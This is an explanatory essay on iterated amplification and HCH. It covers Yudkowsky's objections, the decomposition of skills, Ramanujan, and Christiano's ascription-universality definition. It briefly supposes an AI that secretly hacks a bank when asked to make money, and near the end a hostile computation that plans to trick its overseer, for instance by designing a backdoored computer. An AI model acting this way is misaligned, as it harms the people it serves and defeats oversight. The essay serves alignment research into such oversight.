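Yudkowsky's doubts concern the low end of the scale. In the exchange published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says that the realistic version of the plan, as he understands it, starts with agents less intelligent than the average person. He pictures people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day. On the usual IQ scale, about a quarter of the population scores below 90. Yudkowsky isn't sure that a system of such people, however large, "ever gets to the point of inventing fire or the wheel".

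Real people invented the wheel, and there is no reason to think that they were all exceptional. But they lived for decades, and they could watch each other work, handle the materials and pass on skills without putting them into words. Yudkowsky's example removes all of this and also lowers their intelligence, so we can't tell which change causes the failure. He has much less doubt about "a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos", which he believes could do good things. This suggests that a good part of his doubt comes from limiting each person to a single day. In a similar example of his, people who start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening have to invent an algorithm that depends on calculus.

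His other argument doesn't depend on anyone's lifespan. It considers a neural network that plays Go and can feed its internal state back into itself, so it can run for any number of steps. Its moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer. Someone trains another network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, starts from there, runs it for longer, trains again, and expects the moves to keep improving. But by assumption, the original network doesn't get arbitrarily better with more steps, so the procedure only brings it to its limit faster.

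Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification, but Yudkowsky thinks the two differ. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations of the game and can check its judgement against the rules, which determine who has won, whereas the imaginary network has only its own estimate of how well it is doing. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if the thing being amplified has "within itself the capability to be very smart in the limit".

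Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thinks that humans, even those with only a short time, "will eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions we face".

This reply defends a weaker claim than universality. The tree's capability can have a ceiling, as long as the ceiling is high enough for the questions we face. A commenter under *Capability amplification* took a similar position. He was optimistic that a human thinking for a long time could be superhuman by current standards, but noted that amplification requires that thinking to be structured in a particular way. A high ceiling might be enough for a plan meant to help people through a dangerous period, but any ceiling will eventually be a problem for a plan that has to keep up with every other kind of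 AI system indefinitely.

The bound Christiano conceded also depends on what counts as the human thinking. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan has argued that nothing is beyond human understanding, given enough patience and a very large notebook. With an unlimited notebook, a person could emulate a superintelligence by hand, though this might take billions of years and the person would not understand what they were emulating. If Christiano's "arbitrarily long" includes such cases, the bound excludes almost nothing. The bound is lower if the phrase covers only thinking that the person follows, and then it matters whether people converge on the truth.

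Zhu suggests that there is also a threshold of rationality, which some humans may have passed. People above it would end up believing only correct conclusions if they thought for long enough and nobody tried to manipulate them. He describes them as aware of their blind spots and keen to remove them, with beliefs that tend to become more true over time. Intelligence alone wouldn't ensure this. A brilliant person with a fixed idea might spend two billion years elaborating it, and everyone in a tree of his copies would share the idea, which is a problem the Go network has too.

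The problem is more serious for some questions than for others, so the threshold may be lower for some subjects. In mathematics, a node can check each step of a proof, so a tree can tell a correct argument from one that is merely appealing, much as AlphaGo can tell a win from a loss. If the question is what a good society looks like, the tree can consult only its members' opinions, and more thinking might refine those opinions or just make them more elaborate.

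An obvious response is to use more capable nodes, but these may be dangerous themselves. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would already have to be a powerful general intelligence to imitate even people with an IQ of 90 closely enough that the imitations remain generally intelligent and well-behaved inside a strange bureaucracy. Zhu's FAQ describes starting instead with a restricted question-answering system, for example one with little time to reflect on each question, which is too limited to do anything dangerous that its overseer couldn't recognize. The plan works only if some system is both above the capability threshold and limited enough to be safe, and neither Zhu nor Christiano shows that such a system exists.

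### Looking for the threshold

In the MIRI exchange, Christiano's answer to the wheel example was to "actually run the experiment". The experimenters would keep the node fixed, with the same person or model, time limit, page length and instructions, and give trees of increasing size a set of problems that no single node can solve. If performance levels off while some problems remain unsolved, that kind of node is not capable enough. They would then repeat the test with more capable nodes, and the threshold is roughly the ability at which the plateau disappears.

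The instructions have to stay fixed because otherwise the experimenters supply some of the ability themselves. If they see the tree failing and add an instruction to try backtracking, they have supplied an idea the tree was supposed to find. The tree should also be compared with one node working alone, with notes, for as long as the whole tree. Christiano concedes that a tree could do no better than this, so a gap between the two would measure what is lost by dividing the work. If both levelled off at the same point, the node's ability would be the limit.

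Plateaus are easy to misread. If weak and strong nodes level off at the same point, the cause is probably something they share, such as the length of the page. A tree that is improving slowly can also appear stuck. In the toy curve, nodes of ability 1.1 are above the threshold, but enlarging the tree in three steps to 1,331 nodes raises its ability only from 1.10 to 1.42. An experimenter who stopped there might well report a plateau. Steady improvement up to a million nodes also doesn't rule out a ceiling at a billion.

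Before running any test, Christiano also wanted to settle what Yudkowsky expected a tree to be unable to do. He thought trees could do things that looked to him even harder than inventing the calculus-based algorithm in Yudkowsky's example. But he didn't know whether Yudkowsky would agree that they were harder, and if he didn't, a tree's success at them would not have changed his mind.

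## Concepts and skills that do not fit into one consultation

The algorithm in Yudkowsky's example is Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Some training methods use both the slope of the network's error and how that slope changes. For a network with a million parameters, the table of those changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization computes how the slope changes along a few chosen directions, without writing out the table, and combines the results into one good adjustment of the parameters.

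In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky asks how a tree could invent this method if every member is a copy of one clever person who starts out knowing only arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most one day, which is long enough to understand algebra but not to reach calculus.

Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimization because he knew of no simple metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design. Second derivatives, by contrast, can be explained as acceleration, which most people can follow without having studied calculus. Even if a good metaphor for Hessian-free optimization existed, he thought a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. He admitted the example was slightly obsolete, since nobody used the method any more, but this doesn't affect the argument.

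The one-day limit exists because the plan is to train a model on examples of what people in the tree do, and real people have to produce those examples. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the designers couldn't collect enough of them if each took a person a month. Making the tree larger doesn't relax this limit.

Some of the algorithm is within reach of a person who knows only algebra. Suppose that a network has just two parameters, x and y, and that its error is x²y. Suppose also that someone has left a note with the formulas for the two slopes, 2xy in the x direction and x² in the y direction. At x = 1 and y = 2, the slopes are 4 and 1. To see how they change when both parameters grow together, the person adds a small amount h to each:

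- The first slope becomes 2(1 + h)(2 + h) = 4 + 6h + 2h².
- The second slope becomes (1 + h)² = 1 + 2h + h².

Subtracting the old slopes and dividing by h gives 6 + 2h and 2 + h, which are very close to 6 and 2 if h is tiny. This is the central operation of Hessian-free optimization, and the person has done it without filling in the table. But they don't know why anyone would want these two numbers, and they relied on a note they couldn't have written. Yudkowsky's challenge is about inventing the method, which requires someone to see how the numbers are useful.

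### The Chinese Room

Yudkowsky sees only two ways for the tree to succeed. Either somebody in it understands the idea, which takes longer than a day, or nobody does and the members are running a program that does the understanding for them. In the second case, he compares each member to "an immortal dog" trained to operate a Turing machine.

The comparison comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the replies are so good that people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because the person in it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks this inference is wrong and that the whole system can understand Chinese even if the person doesn't.

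However, a system that understands things the person inside it doesn't can also lack things that the person has. Suppose someone passes in a menu in Chinese and asks what the room would like to eat. The person follows the rules and produces an order, but their own taste in food doesn't affect it, because they don't know that they are ordering. Yudkowsky expects the same to happen to good intentions. Even if we filled a tree with kind and honest people and let them write a different symbol whenever they disagreed with the rules, they couldn't steer the outcome, because they wouldn't know whether the program was using Hessian-free optimization for good or for evil.

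Yudkowsky called such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Christiano had described to him a large system of people who each live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, without anyone having a picture of the whole. Yudkowsky reported that Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

Simulation without understanding is mainly a safety problem, but it can also limit what the tree can do. One commenter considered the task of figuring out how to copy a human mind into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter argued that however the tree divides this task, some part will require the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist. If the consultations are too short for that, the reasoning has to happen on a virtual machine in which the people are "human transistors". Well-meaning members who don't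 know how to make such a machine safe would refuse to run it, and the tree would fail at the task. If they ran it anyway, they might succeed and cause a catastrophe. The proofs about Turing machines count every program a tree could execute, including many that careful people would refuse to run.

Christiano had told Yudkowsky that his argument never depended on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful optimization between them, and said that this would put the plan "back to square one". But he disagreed that the only options are one person who understands everything and a program that no one understands. Many people might each understand a part, and these parts might together make up an understanding of the whole. He described this as a disagreement about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, which he hoped experiments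 would settle.

He did not intend to test Hessian-free optimization itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the exchange in his newsletter, leaned slightly towards Yudkowsky's side. Shah had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed, but he was optimistic that experiments could show whether this was true. Ought later ran trials with people.

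### What a successor can learn from notes

Real scientists face a similar problem. None of them lives long enough to rediscover everything in their field, so they read what earlier scientists wrote. In the comments under Yudkowsky's challenge, Christiano asked whether one scientist who thinks for a year would really do better than 100,000 scientists who each think for a week, one after another, for a total of more than 1,900 years.

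The commenter who had written about transistors conceded this. They thought it plausible that large teams of scientists working for one week each could safely reproduce any intellectual progress humans have made, but were much more doubtful about scientists working for ten minutes each. Ten million of these would have about 190 years of working time in total, but the commenter didn't believe they could match a single scientist working for one week, except by acting as transistors.

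The two cases differ in how much time people have left after catching up. The commenter guessed that a newcomer might need a day or two to absorb everything their predecessors had worked out, which leaves most of a week for new work. If we assume that people read 250 words per minute, we can see how the time left depends on the length of a consultation.

| Length of a consultation | Time left after 2,500 words of notes | Time left after 30,000 words | Time left after 120,000 words |
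|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | Can't finish reading | Can't finish reading |
| One day of 8 hours | 98% | 75% | None |
| One week of 40 hours | Over 99% | 95% | 80% |

Adding more consultations doesn't change any of these figures. They are also optimistic, because learning calculus takes longer than reading a textbook at 250 words per minute. Another commenter imagined a scientist who spends a whole week absorbing the work so far and then vanishes, followed by a replacement who does the same the next week.

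Christiano answers that no one has to read all the notes, because the tree can distribute the knowledge as well as the work. He gave the example of a theory in which reality is the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One person can be responsible for A and another for B, and people who want to use the theory can ask both. Similarly, in calculus, one node could have the rule for the slope of a power and another the rule for the slope of a product, and a node that needed the slopes of x²y could consult both. The note in our example could have been produced this way.

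He claimed that anything people can formalize can be spread out in this way. On this view, intuition is a much faster way to reach conclusions that the formal rules would also reach. He didn't mind that the rules are slow, because in iterated amplification nobody ever runs the whole tree.

This is a good answer for calculus that is already in a textbook, but it is less convincing for inventing calculus, because someone first had to see that slopes were worth having rules for. A member who knows algebra might take a small step in that direction, for example by noticing that (x + h)² − x² always leaves 2x when you divide by h and make h tiny. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a long series of such steps leads to Hessian-free optimization, and being able to store the finished rules doesn't settle that. Giving everyone a better education at the start doesn't either, because if the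 members already knew calculus, Yudkowsky could pose the same challenge with a concept that takes longer than a day to learn from there.

Christiano also acknowledged that people who handle a theory purely by its formal rules may not be able to tell whether it only makes predictions or is optimizing for something harmful.

The commenter who imagined the vanishing scientists thought that research involves a lot of information that doesn't compress well. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as how much of each product a factory should make, is easy to divide among workers. One table of numbers holds all the information needed to continue, so a worker can perform a single step and hand the table to someone else. But a researcher also remembers which approaches they have tried and what they thought of each, and what they learn from one approach may change how they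 judge the others. In a tree, such lessons can't pass directly from one branch to another.

Christiano replied that a node could get the same effect by rerunning the entire other branch as one of its own subquestions. This would be extremely wasteful, but he saw no harm in waste within a tree that no one runs. He asked for an example of understanding in modern science that many short-lived people couldn't collectively hold. The request is reasonable, but an example would be hard to give in a comment, because anything someone can describe completely in writing could also be put into notes.

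Strong HCH seems to solve the problem of learning time altogether. In Ought's description, whoever sends a message to a copy gets back a reply and a pointer to the copy's new state. Older pointers keep working, so the asker can return to any earlier state and take the conversation in a different direction, or pass the pointers on to others. If one copy of Hugh had spent a day on algebra, any node in the tree could resume from his state that evening and start him on calculus. After a few hundred such days, the tree would have a trained mathematician to consult.

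But he would no longer be a person who lives for one day. Yudkowsky's challenge limits each copy to one *cumulative* day, which excludes this solution, and the cost of training examples gives the designers another reason to exclude it. Real people also can't be restored to an earlier state, since, as Ought notes, humans are not data structures of this kind. The nearest substitute is to give a new person the transcript of the earlier conversation, but that person then needs the reading time shown in the table. A language model is easier to restore, since the same text puts it back in the same state, but everything it learned in the conversation has to fit into that text.

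### Skills that their owners can't explain

Notes are useful only if people can put what they know into words. Wei Dai, who has written many detailed criticisms of Christiano's plans, gave the example of translation. A bilingual person has seen many English phrases alongside their French equivalents and learned to predict one from the other. They can use this skill only by reading a sentence and letting the translation come to them. They can't observe how they do it, so they can't break it into steps for others to carry out.

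A tree loses a skill when each node sees less text than the skill requires. If a node may read a full page, a bilingual Hugh can translate any sentence he receives. Christiano's more cautious designs show each node much less than that, so no translator reads the whole sentence. If Hugh sees only the French word *avocat*, he can't tell whether it means "lawyer" or "avocado". He can ask another node whether the sentence mentions courts or salads, but a bilingual reader uses hundreds of such clues without being aware of them. Even a full page is too little for some skills, such as giving every character in a novel a consistent voice, which a translator can do after months with the book.

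Christiano accepted the loss and wrote, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway." As a result, his tree of impoverished overseers ends up recommending a dictionary.

He didn't think this counted against universality, because a person's French is a collection of facts about the world they learned from examples, and nobody expected a tree to produce such facts by thinking. We should therefore imagine that Hugh never learned French, and give his tree dictionaries, grammars and a library of translated books. If the tree could learn to translate well from these, it would have lost nothing important.

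Some unspoken rules are easy to recover this way. English speakers say "a big red balloon", never "a red big balloon", but few could explain why. A tree that had lost this habit could count how often "big red" and "red big" occur in a library, and do the same for other pairs of adjectives. Each node would understand its part. But someone in the tree would first have to suspect that word order matters here, and a good translation depends on a vast number of such regularities, many of which no linguist has described. The best translation programs are neural networks that learned from this kind of text, and they provide no better explanation of their skill than a bilingual person can. If the tree built such a network to recover its French, it would again be running something that no one in it understood.

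Wei Dai thought the problem went deeper, because breaking down a task might itself be such a skill. To split up a request, a person has to grasp what the asker meant, which takes a sense of language and of other people that they can't spell out. If the tree also divides the work of understanding the request into small pieces, it loses access to this knowledge. Wei Dai expected the result to be overly literal. Like someone with a shallow command of a language, the tree would often miss that a sentence has two meanings, and would misread requests without anyone in it realizing that there was anything to ask about. In one of his examples, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would consider this wrong.

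Christiano classed the bank example as a lack of competence rather than a failure to try to help, and he thought a system could probably become competent enough to avoid it. He agreed that a small core of simple responses could not reliably detect ambiguity, but he hoped the tree would get better at detecting it as it grew, just as it would at everything else.

Wei Dai didn't see what the tree would offer over ordinary machine learning if its lower levels only carried out literal instructions and it had to learn language and common sense from outside sources. Ordinary machine learning can learn from the same sources. Christiano preferred a tree because people would supply the thinking that makes its picture of the world accurate, and so would understand how that thinking works. This reason applies to the adjectives but not to skills that the tree can recover only by training a network, and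 no one knows what share of useful human skills those are.

### Ramanujan and the house numbers

The tree needs no information about the outside world to do mathematics, so Christiano can't attribute a lost mathematical skill to missing facts. The forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a test case for, roughly, whether the tree would know everything that a reasoner like him knows. Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, mostly equations and identities. Other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them, but he often credited his insights to his family goddess.

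One story in the post is about a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x?

The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and the numbers from 1 to x add up to x(x + 1)/2. All the numbers on the street add up to n(n + 1)/2. The two sides are therefore equal when

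x(x − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2

which simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. So we are looking for a street whose house numbers add up to a perfect square.

A tree can find it by brute force, with the root assigning a separate node to check each of the 451 possible values of n. Every node understands its own task completely. The node that receives n = 100 works out that the sum is 5,050, which lies between 71² = 5,041 and 72² = 5,184, so it answers no. Only the node with n = 288 answers yes, because 288 × 289 / 2 = 41,616 = 204². The street therefore has 288 houses, and the house is number 204.

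Ramanujan instead answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When his friend Mahalanobis asked how, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "then the answer came to my mind".

We can reconstruct how such an answer works. Multiplying x² = n(n + 1)/2 by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

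Mathematicians call an equation of this form a Pell equation. If we divide it by x², we see that the square of (2n + 1)/x is only slightly more than 8, so the fraction itself must be very close to the square root of 8. Continued fractions are the standard tool for finding fractions that are unusually close to a given number. The one for the square root of 8 is

√8 = 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …))))

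with 1 and 4 alternating forever. Cutting it off after an even number of terms gives a solution each time, with 2n + 1 on top and x at the bottom.

| Terms kept | Fraction | Houses on the street (n) | House number (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 17/6 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 99/35 | 49 | 35 |
| 8 | 577/204 | 288 | 204 |
| 10 | 3363/1189 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

We learn nothing about the last row from the tree's 451 checks. To reach it, the tree would have to try another 1,181 streets, and each further solution is a street with almost six times as many houses as the one before. The twentieth solution is a street with about 500 trillion houses, which the continued fraction reaches in 40 terms.

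According to the post, verbal, step-by-step reasoning is enough to *verify* Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have done for decades, but there is no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. The post raises the same doubt about how any mathematician thinks. One commenter guessed that the tree would need to work out how a machine with such intuitions functions and then reason in the same way, which might take a great deal of work.

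Another commenter replied that the stories about Ramanujan exaggerate. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see within a minute that the puzzle leads to a Pell equation, and would then think of continued fractions almost instantly, because the connection is famous. Ramanujan had used continued fractions throughout his work. The commenter also mentioned the story in which the mathematician G. H. Hardy visits Ramanujan in hospital and calls his taxi's number, 1729, dull. Ramanujan answers that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He already knew this, having written it in a notebook before he came to England. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

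If Berndt is right, Ramanujan thought in the same kind of way as other great mathematicians, which removes the most mysterious part of the objection but doesn't make the task much easier for a tree of one-day people. By the commenter's own account, mathematicians see such connections quickly because they have spent hundreds or thousands of hours on one area of mathematics. If Hugh is Ramanujan, every node has that experience and the equation easily fits on a page, but the tree has to work without that experience if Hugh learned algebra this morning.

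It might still find a general rule for this puzzle. Checking every street up to 500 turns up four solutions, in which the house numbers are 1, 6, 35 and 204. A node that received this list might notice that each number from the third on is six times the previous one minus the one before that, as in 6 × 35 − 6 = 204. It would then predict 1,189 as the next, correctly. Another node could write m for 2n + 1 and prove with algebra alone that any solution leads to a larger one, by putting 3m + 8x in place of m and m + 3x in place of x:

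(3m + 8x)² − 8(m + 3x)² = m² − 8x²

The tree would then have a rule as fast as Ramanujan's, although nobody in it had heard of continued fractions. It could discover the rule because the first few solutions are small enough to find by brute force, and they reveal the pattern. The post's doubt is more justified for theorems whose small cases don't reveal a pattern.

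## Ascription universality: a test of whether the tree knows what another system knows

To decide whether a tree would know everything Ramanujan knew, we need to define what it means for one system to know what another knows. Christiano proposed a definition in 2019, in *Towards formalizing universality*. He called it ascription universality, where "ascription" means attributing beliefs to something. He expected better definitions to follow, and chose an awkward name partly to save better names for them.

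The definition compares a question-answering system, A, with an arbitrary computation, C. A could be a consultation tree, and C could be a chess program, a trained neural network or a simulation of Ramanujan's brain. Roughly, A is universal if we would still rely on its answers after learning what any C believes. This is a more exact version of the claim that a tree can match any reasoning. If the tree's capability has a ceiling, some C knows things that no tree of a suitable size knows.

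### What A and C believe

We find out what A believes by asking it. If we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and A answers "probably", we attribute that belief to A. This method would miss the beliefs of someone who lies or speaks only Spanish. But we don't count knowledge that A can't or won't put into an answer, because the people who rely on A can't use it.

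C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows several ways of ascribing beliefs to it. If C does answer questions in some code, we can take its answers at face value or work out which hidden facts would explain them. We can also assume that C has a goal and infer its beliefs from what it does. For example, if we assume that a chess program wants to win, we might infer from its move in a given position that it believes Black wins a particular line of play, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn's head start).

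A third way is to see how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose that C outputs 1 when we give it the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. We can then say C knows that 113327 is prime. But 113327 is prime and could not have been composite, so it isn't obvious what "would have" means here. Christiano didn't know whether anyone could make this idea precise.

These methods can give different results for the same program. If we assume the chess program wants to pass for a human player, its moves reveal beliefs about people instead of winning. We can also attribute beliefs to one part of a program. For example, a part that arranges data in memory has beliefs about how the rest of the program will use that data. Christiano requires A to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable method attributes to C, rather than trying to pick out the beliefs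 C really has.

Christiano calls a method reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. We could write a procedure that factors a 500-digit number and then ascribes knowledge of the factors to a thermostat, but the procedure would have done all the factoring. He had no exact definition of "reasonable" and called this the biggest source of informality in the proposal.

### Comparing two forecasters

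We can't define a better-informed system as one whose beliefs are more accurate on every question, because no system meets that standard. Even learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. Someone who sees the barometer fall will raise their estimate of the chance of rain, and if the day stays dry, that estimate will have been further from the truth than the estimate of someone who never looked.

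Christiano instead takes the viewpoint of a judge and considers whom the judge would trust. One set of beliefs epistemically dominates another if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

- 𝔼 stands for the judge's expectations, meaning the judge's best estimate of any quantity.
- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the two sets of beliefs, which the judge doesn't know in full. The condition defines when 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼².
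- X is a quantity whose values stay within fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an estimate of X is a probability.
- Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given that".

The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the judge, having learned Φ, expects 𝔼¹ to estimate. If the two are always equal, the judge trusts 𝔼¹ completely and has nothing to gain from 𝔼².

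Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the chance of rain, and the judge considers 120 similar days. Anna always says either 80% or 20%, and Ben always says either 60% or 40%. The table gives the number of rainy days the judge expects for each combination of forecasts, in two cases.

| Anna says | Ben says | Days | Rainy days, case 1 | Rainy days, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 40 | 32 | 36 |
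| 80% | 40% | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 20% | 40% | 40 | 8 | 4 |

In case 1, Anna dominates Ben on this question. Ben's forecast helps the judge only as evidence of what Anna thinks. If the judge learns that Anna's forecast is above 50% and Ben's is below it, the judge expects rain on 16 days out of 20, or 80%, which matches Anna's forecast. If the judge learns only that Ben's forecast is above 50%, the judge expects rain on 36 days out of 60, or 60%. Anna's average forecast on those days is also 60%, because she says 80% on 40 of them and 20% on the other 20.

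In case 2, it still rains on 48 of the 60 days when Anna says 80%, so her forecasts are as reliable as before, and she is still more accurate than Ben on average. But on the days when she says 80% and Ben says 40%, the judge now expects rain on only 12 days out of 20. The left side of the equation is 60% and the right side is 80%, so Anna doesn't dominate Ben, who must have noticed something that she missed.

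We can also write the condition as 𝔼[X − 𝔼¹[X] | Φ] = 0, which means that the judge cannot predict which way 𝔼¹ will be wrong from anything it learns about the two sets of beliefs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes similar conditions for programs that estimate a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments. Such a program should not be able to predict its own error or how further arguments will change its estimate. Philosophers have studied deference to experts in much the same terms. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) discusses Total Trust, a principle Dorst and colleagues proposed in 2021. Roughly, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least some number, your own should be at least that number too. Christiano's condition is more demanding because the judge may also learn what a rival of the expert believes.

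A property is "nice" if it is simple to define and, whenever it holds, we can confirm it by checking finitely many estimates to a limited number of decimal places. For example, "Anna's forecast is above 50%" is nice, but "Anna's forecast is exactly 50%" isn't, because however many decimal places we check, the next one might differ.

Christiano restricts Φ in this way because X may depend on the beliefs themselves. Suppose X is 1 if Anna gives it a probability below 50%, and 0 otherwise. A judge who learns that her probability is below 50% knows that X is 1, so the judge can't defer to Anna's estimate. The same difficulty affects a theorem in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) about a reasoner that trusts its own future beliefs. The theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at a given probability with a short slope, so the reasoner has only approximate information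 about those beliefs. With a sharp cutoff, the theorem would be false. Christiano considered niceness the minimum needed to avoid a paradox, but wasn't sure he had found the right condition. "Below 50%" is itself a nice property, so requiring niceness doesn't obviously resolve the example with Anna.

Domination also depends on how a system reaches its beliefs. If one program carries out a long calculation and another prints a number that someone typed in, the judge may trust the first and not the second, even when their outputs are the same. The first program can then dominate a rival that the second doesn't.

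### A tree that grows with its rival

No single A can dominate every computation, because some computations will always have more sophisticated beliefs than A. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems A[C], one for each computation C, with more resources when C is more complex. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the answers A[C] gives dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable method ascribes to C.

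He hoped that A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. His comparison is with a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with only a modest slowdown. In reply to a commenter who asked how much simpler than A the computation C had to be, he gave two examples of what he was aiming for:

- Max-HCH with a budget of kn dominates max-HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1.
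- HCH with advice and a budget of kn dominates HCH without advice and with a budget of n.

In the version with advice, one HCH tree scores possible hints by how useful they are for the question, a perfect search finds the best one, and another HCH tree uses it to answer. The hint can be about as long as a description of C.

The constant matters because A[C] is itself a computation, and we may want a larger tree that dominates it. If k is 3 and C uses a million consultations, the first tree needs three million and the second nine million. If the overhead instead squared the number of consultations, the first tree would need a trillion and the second a trillion trillion. A constant of a billion would also satisfy the definition, but the tree would then need too many consultations to be practical against a serious competitor. Christiano hoped the overhead would be small, but he did not prove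 that such a constant exists, let alone that it is small.

One of two ways to match A to C is to make A[C] depend only on C's complexity, so that all computations of the same complexity are matched with the same A. Christiano calls this the idealized case. His example is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. He hoped that a debate with n rounds would dominate any fast computation that switches between "there exists" and "for all" up to n − 1 times, as the quantified formulas do. This requires perfect debaters, just as max-HCH requires a perfect search.

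In practice, nothing is perfect, but A[C] can examine C. If C is the training of a neural network, the people in the tree might have tools that reveal what the network is computing and how that relates to its training data. In a practical debate, the debaters might share the network's internal values throughout training.

The two cases separate the question of whether the procedure would be universal with perfect optimization from the question of whether access to C is a good enough substitute for perfect optimization. Christiano didn't expect any practical version to be universal unless its idealized counterpart was, and he doubted that the practical versions he listed would be universal without an additional mechanism. He thought even the idealized versions would fail if the people in them could receive any kind of message without restriction, so he again wanted to limit what each person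 sees.

### Plans to trick the tree

Christiano wanted this property because C might be hostile. If C makes a plan to trick A[C] and A[C] dominates C, we do not expect the plan to succeed.

Suppose C designs a computer with a backdoor that an attacker could use to take control of it. Let X be 1 if an attacker takes control, and suppose A[C] puts the probability at 1%. The judge then learns that C designed the backdoor on purpose and is confident it will work. By the domination condition, the judge's estimate stays at 1%. If C's confidence were good evidence of danger, A[C] would already have taken it into account, because A[C] knows whatever C knows about the backdoor.

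A commenter asked whether "we do not expect it to succeed" just means a probability below 50%. Christiano replied that it means something much stronger than any fixed probability. If C is up to something and A[C] can't tell, the fact that C is up to something is no evidence that anything bad will happen. His second example was a plan that exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as overlooking certain consequences. A[C] would know about the flaw too, so if it still reasoned that way, it would in some sense be endorsing that reasoning. This reply is less convincing than the one about the backdoor, since people often know about their bad habits but fail to correct them.

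C can still succeed through luck, by relying on an assumption that A[C] considers silly but that turns out to be true. Christiano accepted this. If someone searches through many computations for one that tricks A, they may well find one, but then C should be the whole search, and A has to dominate that.

The same condition would make A[C] a good supervisor for training C. Suppose that A[C] rewards each action by how good it expects the results to be, and that C always takes the action with the higher reward. If C chooses action 1 over action 2, A[C] must expect better results from action 1. Let X be how much better action 1 actually is. A[C]'s estimate of X is positive, so by the domination condition the judge's is too, which means the judge also expects action 1 to be better. For example, if C copied a story from an obscure book, an ordinary reader might reward it, but A[C] would know about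 the copying because C does. The argument covers only choices that A[C] scores.

### Heuristics that work for unknown reasons

The definition may seem too easy to satisfy, because A could ignore any of C's heuristics that the judge doesn't understand. The judge has no reason to trust those heuristics. If the judge does understand and trust a heuristic, A could presumably use it too.

Christiano answers with an algorithm that learns to label images. It starts with images that people have labelled, searches for a simple program that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. Nobody has to understand the program it finds. Suppose the program labelled 95% of earlier test images correctly and assigns a high probability to a new image containing a dog, while A has ignored the program and gives a 50% probability. A judge who sees both estimates will trust the program's because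 of its record, so A doesn't dominate the program.

A could close this gap by running the program and repeating its answer, but that might not be enough. A simple program may "believe" that the image contains a particular curve common in pictures of dogs. A more sophisticated one might draw complex conclusions about the scene that never appear in its label. If the program's success gives us reason to believe these conclusions, A has to know them too. But a program that fits a straight line to data probably has no beliefs beyond its predictions, so A can use it without having to know anything else.

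This raises the standard for a tree that has lost a skill. A tree that recovered its French by training a translation network would translate well, but to be universal it would also have to know whatever else the network had learned about the text and be able to express it in its answers.

Christiano considered limiting the definition to programs that someone had selected because they worked. He decided against it because selection can happen inside a larger computation without anyone arranging it. In a large enough group of people, for instance, some ideas spread and others die out, and the surviving ideas might amount to systems with their own beliefs.

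### Whose judgement counts

Domination is relative to a judge, so A can be universal for one person and not for another. Christiano gives the example of a debate with Alice as its arbiter, which can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Google's engineers might also conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano didn't think this was necessarily a serious problem, because the same is true of anything else the engineers build.

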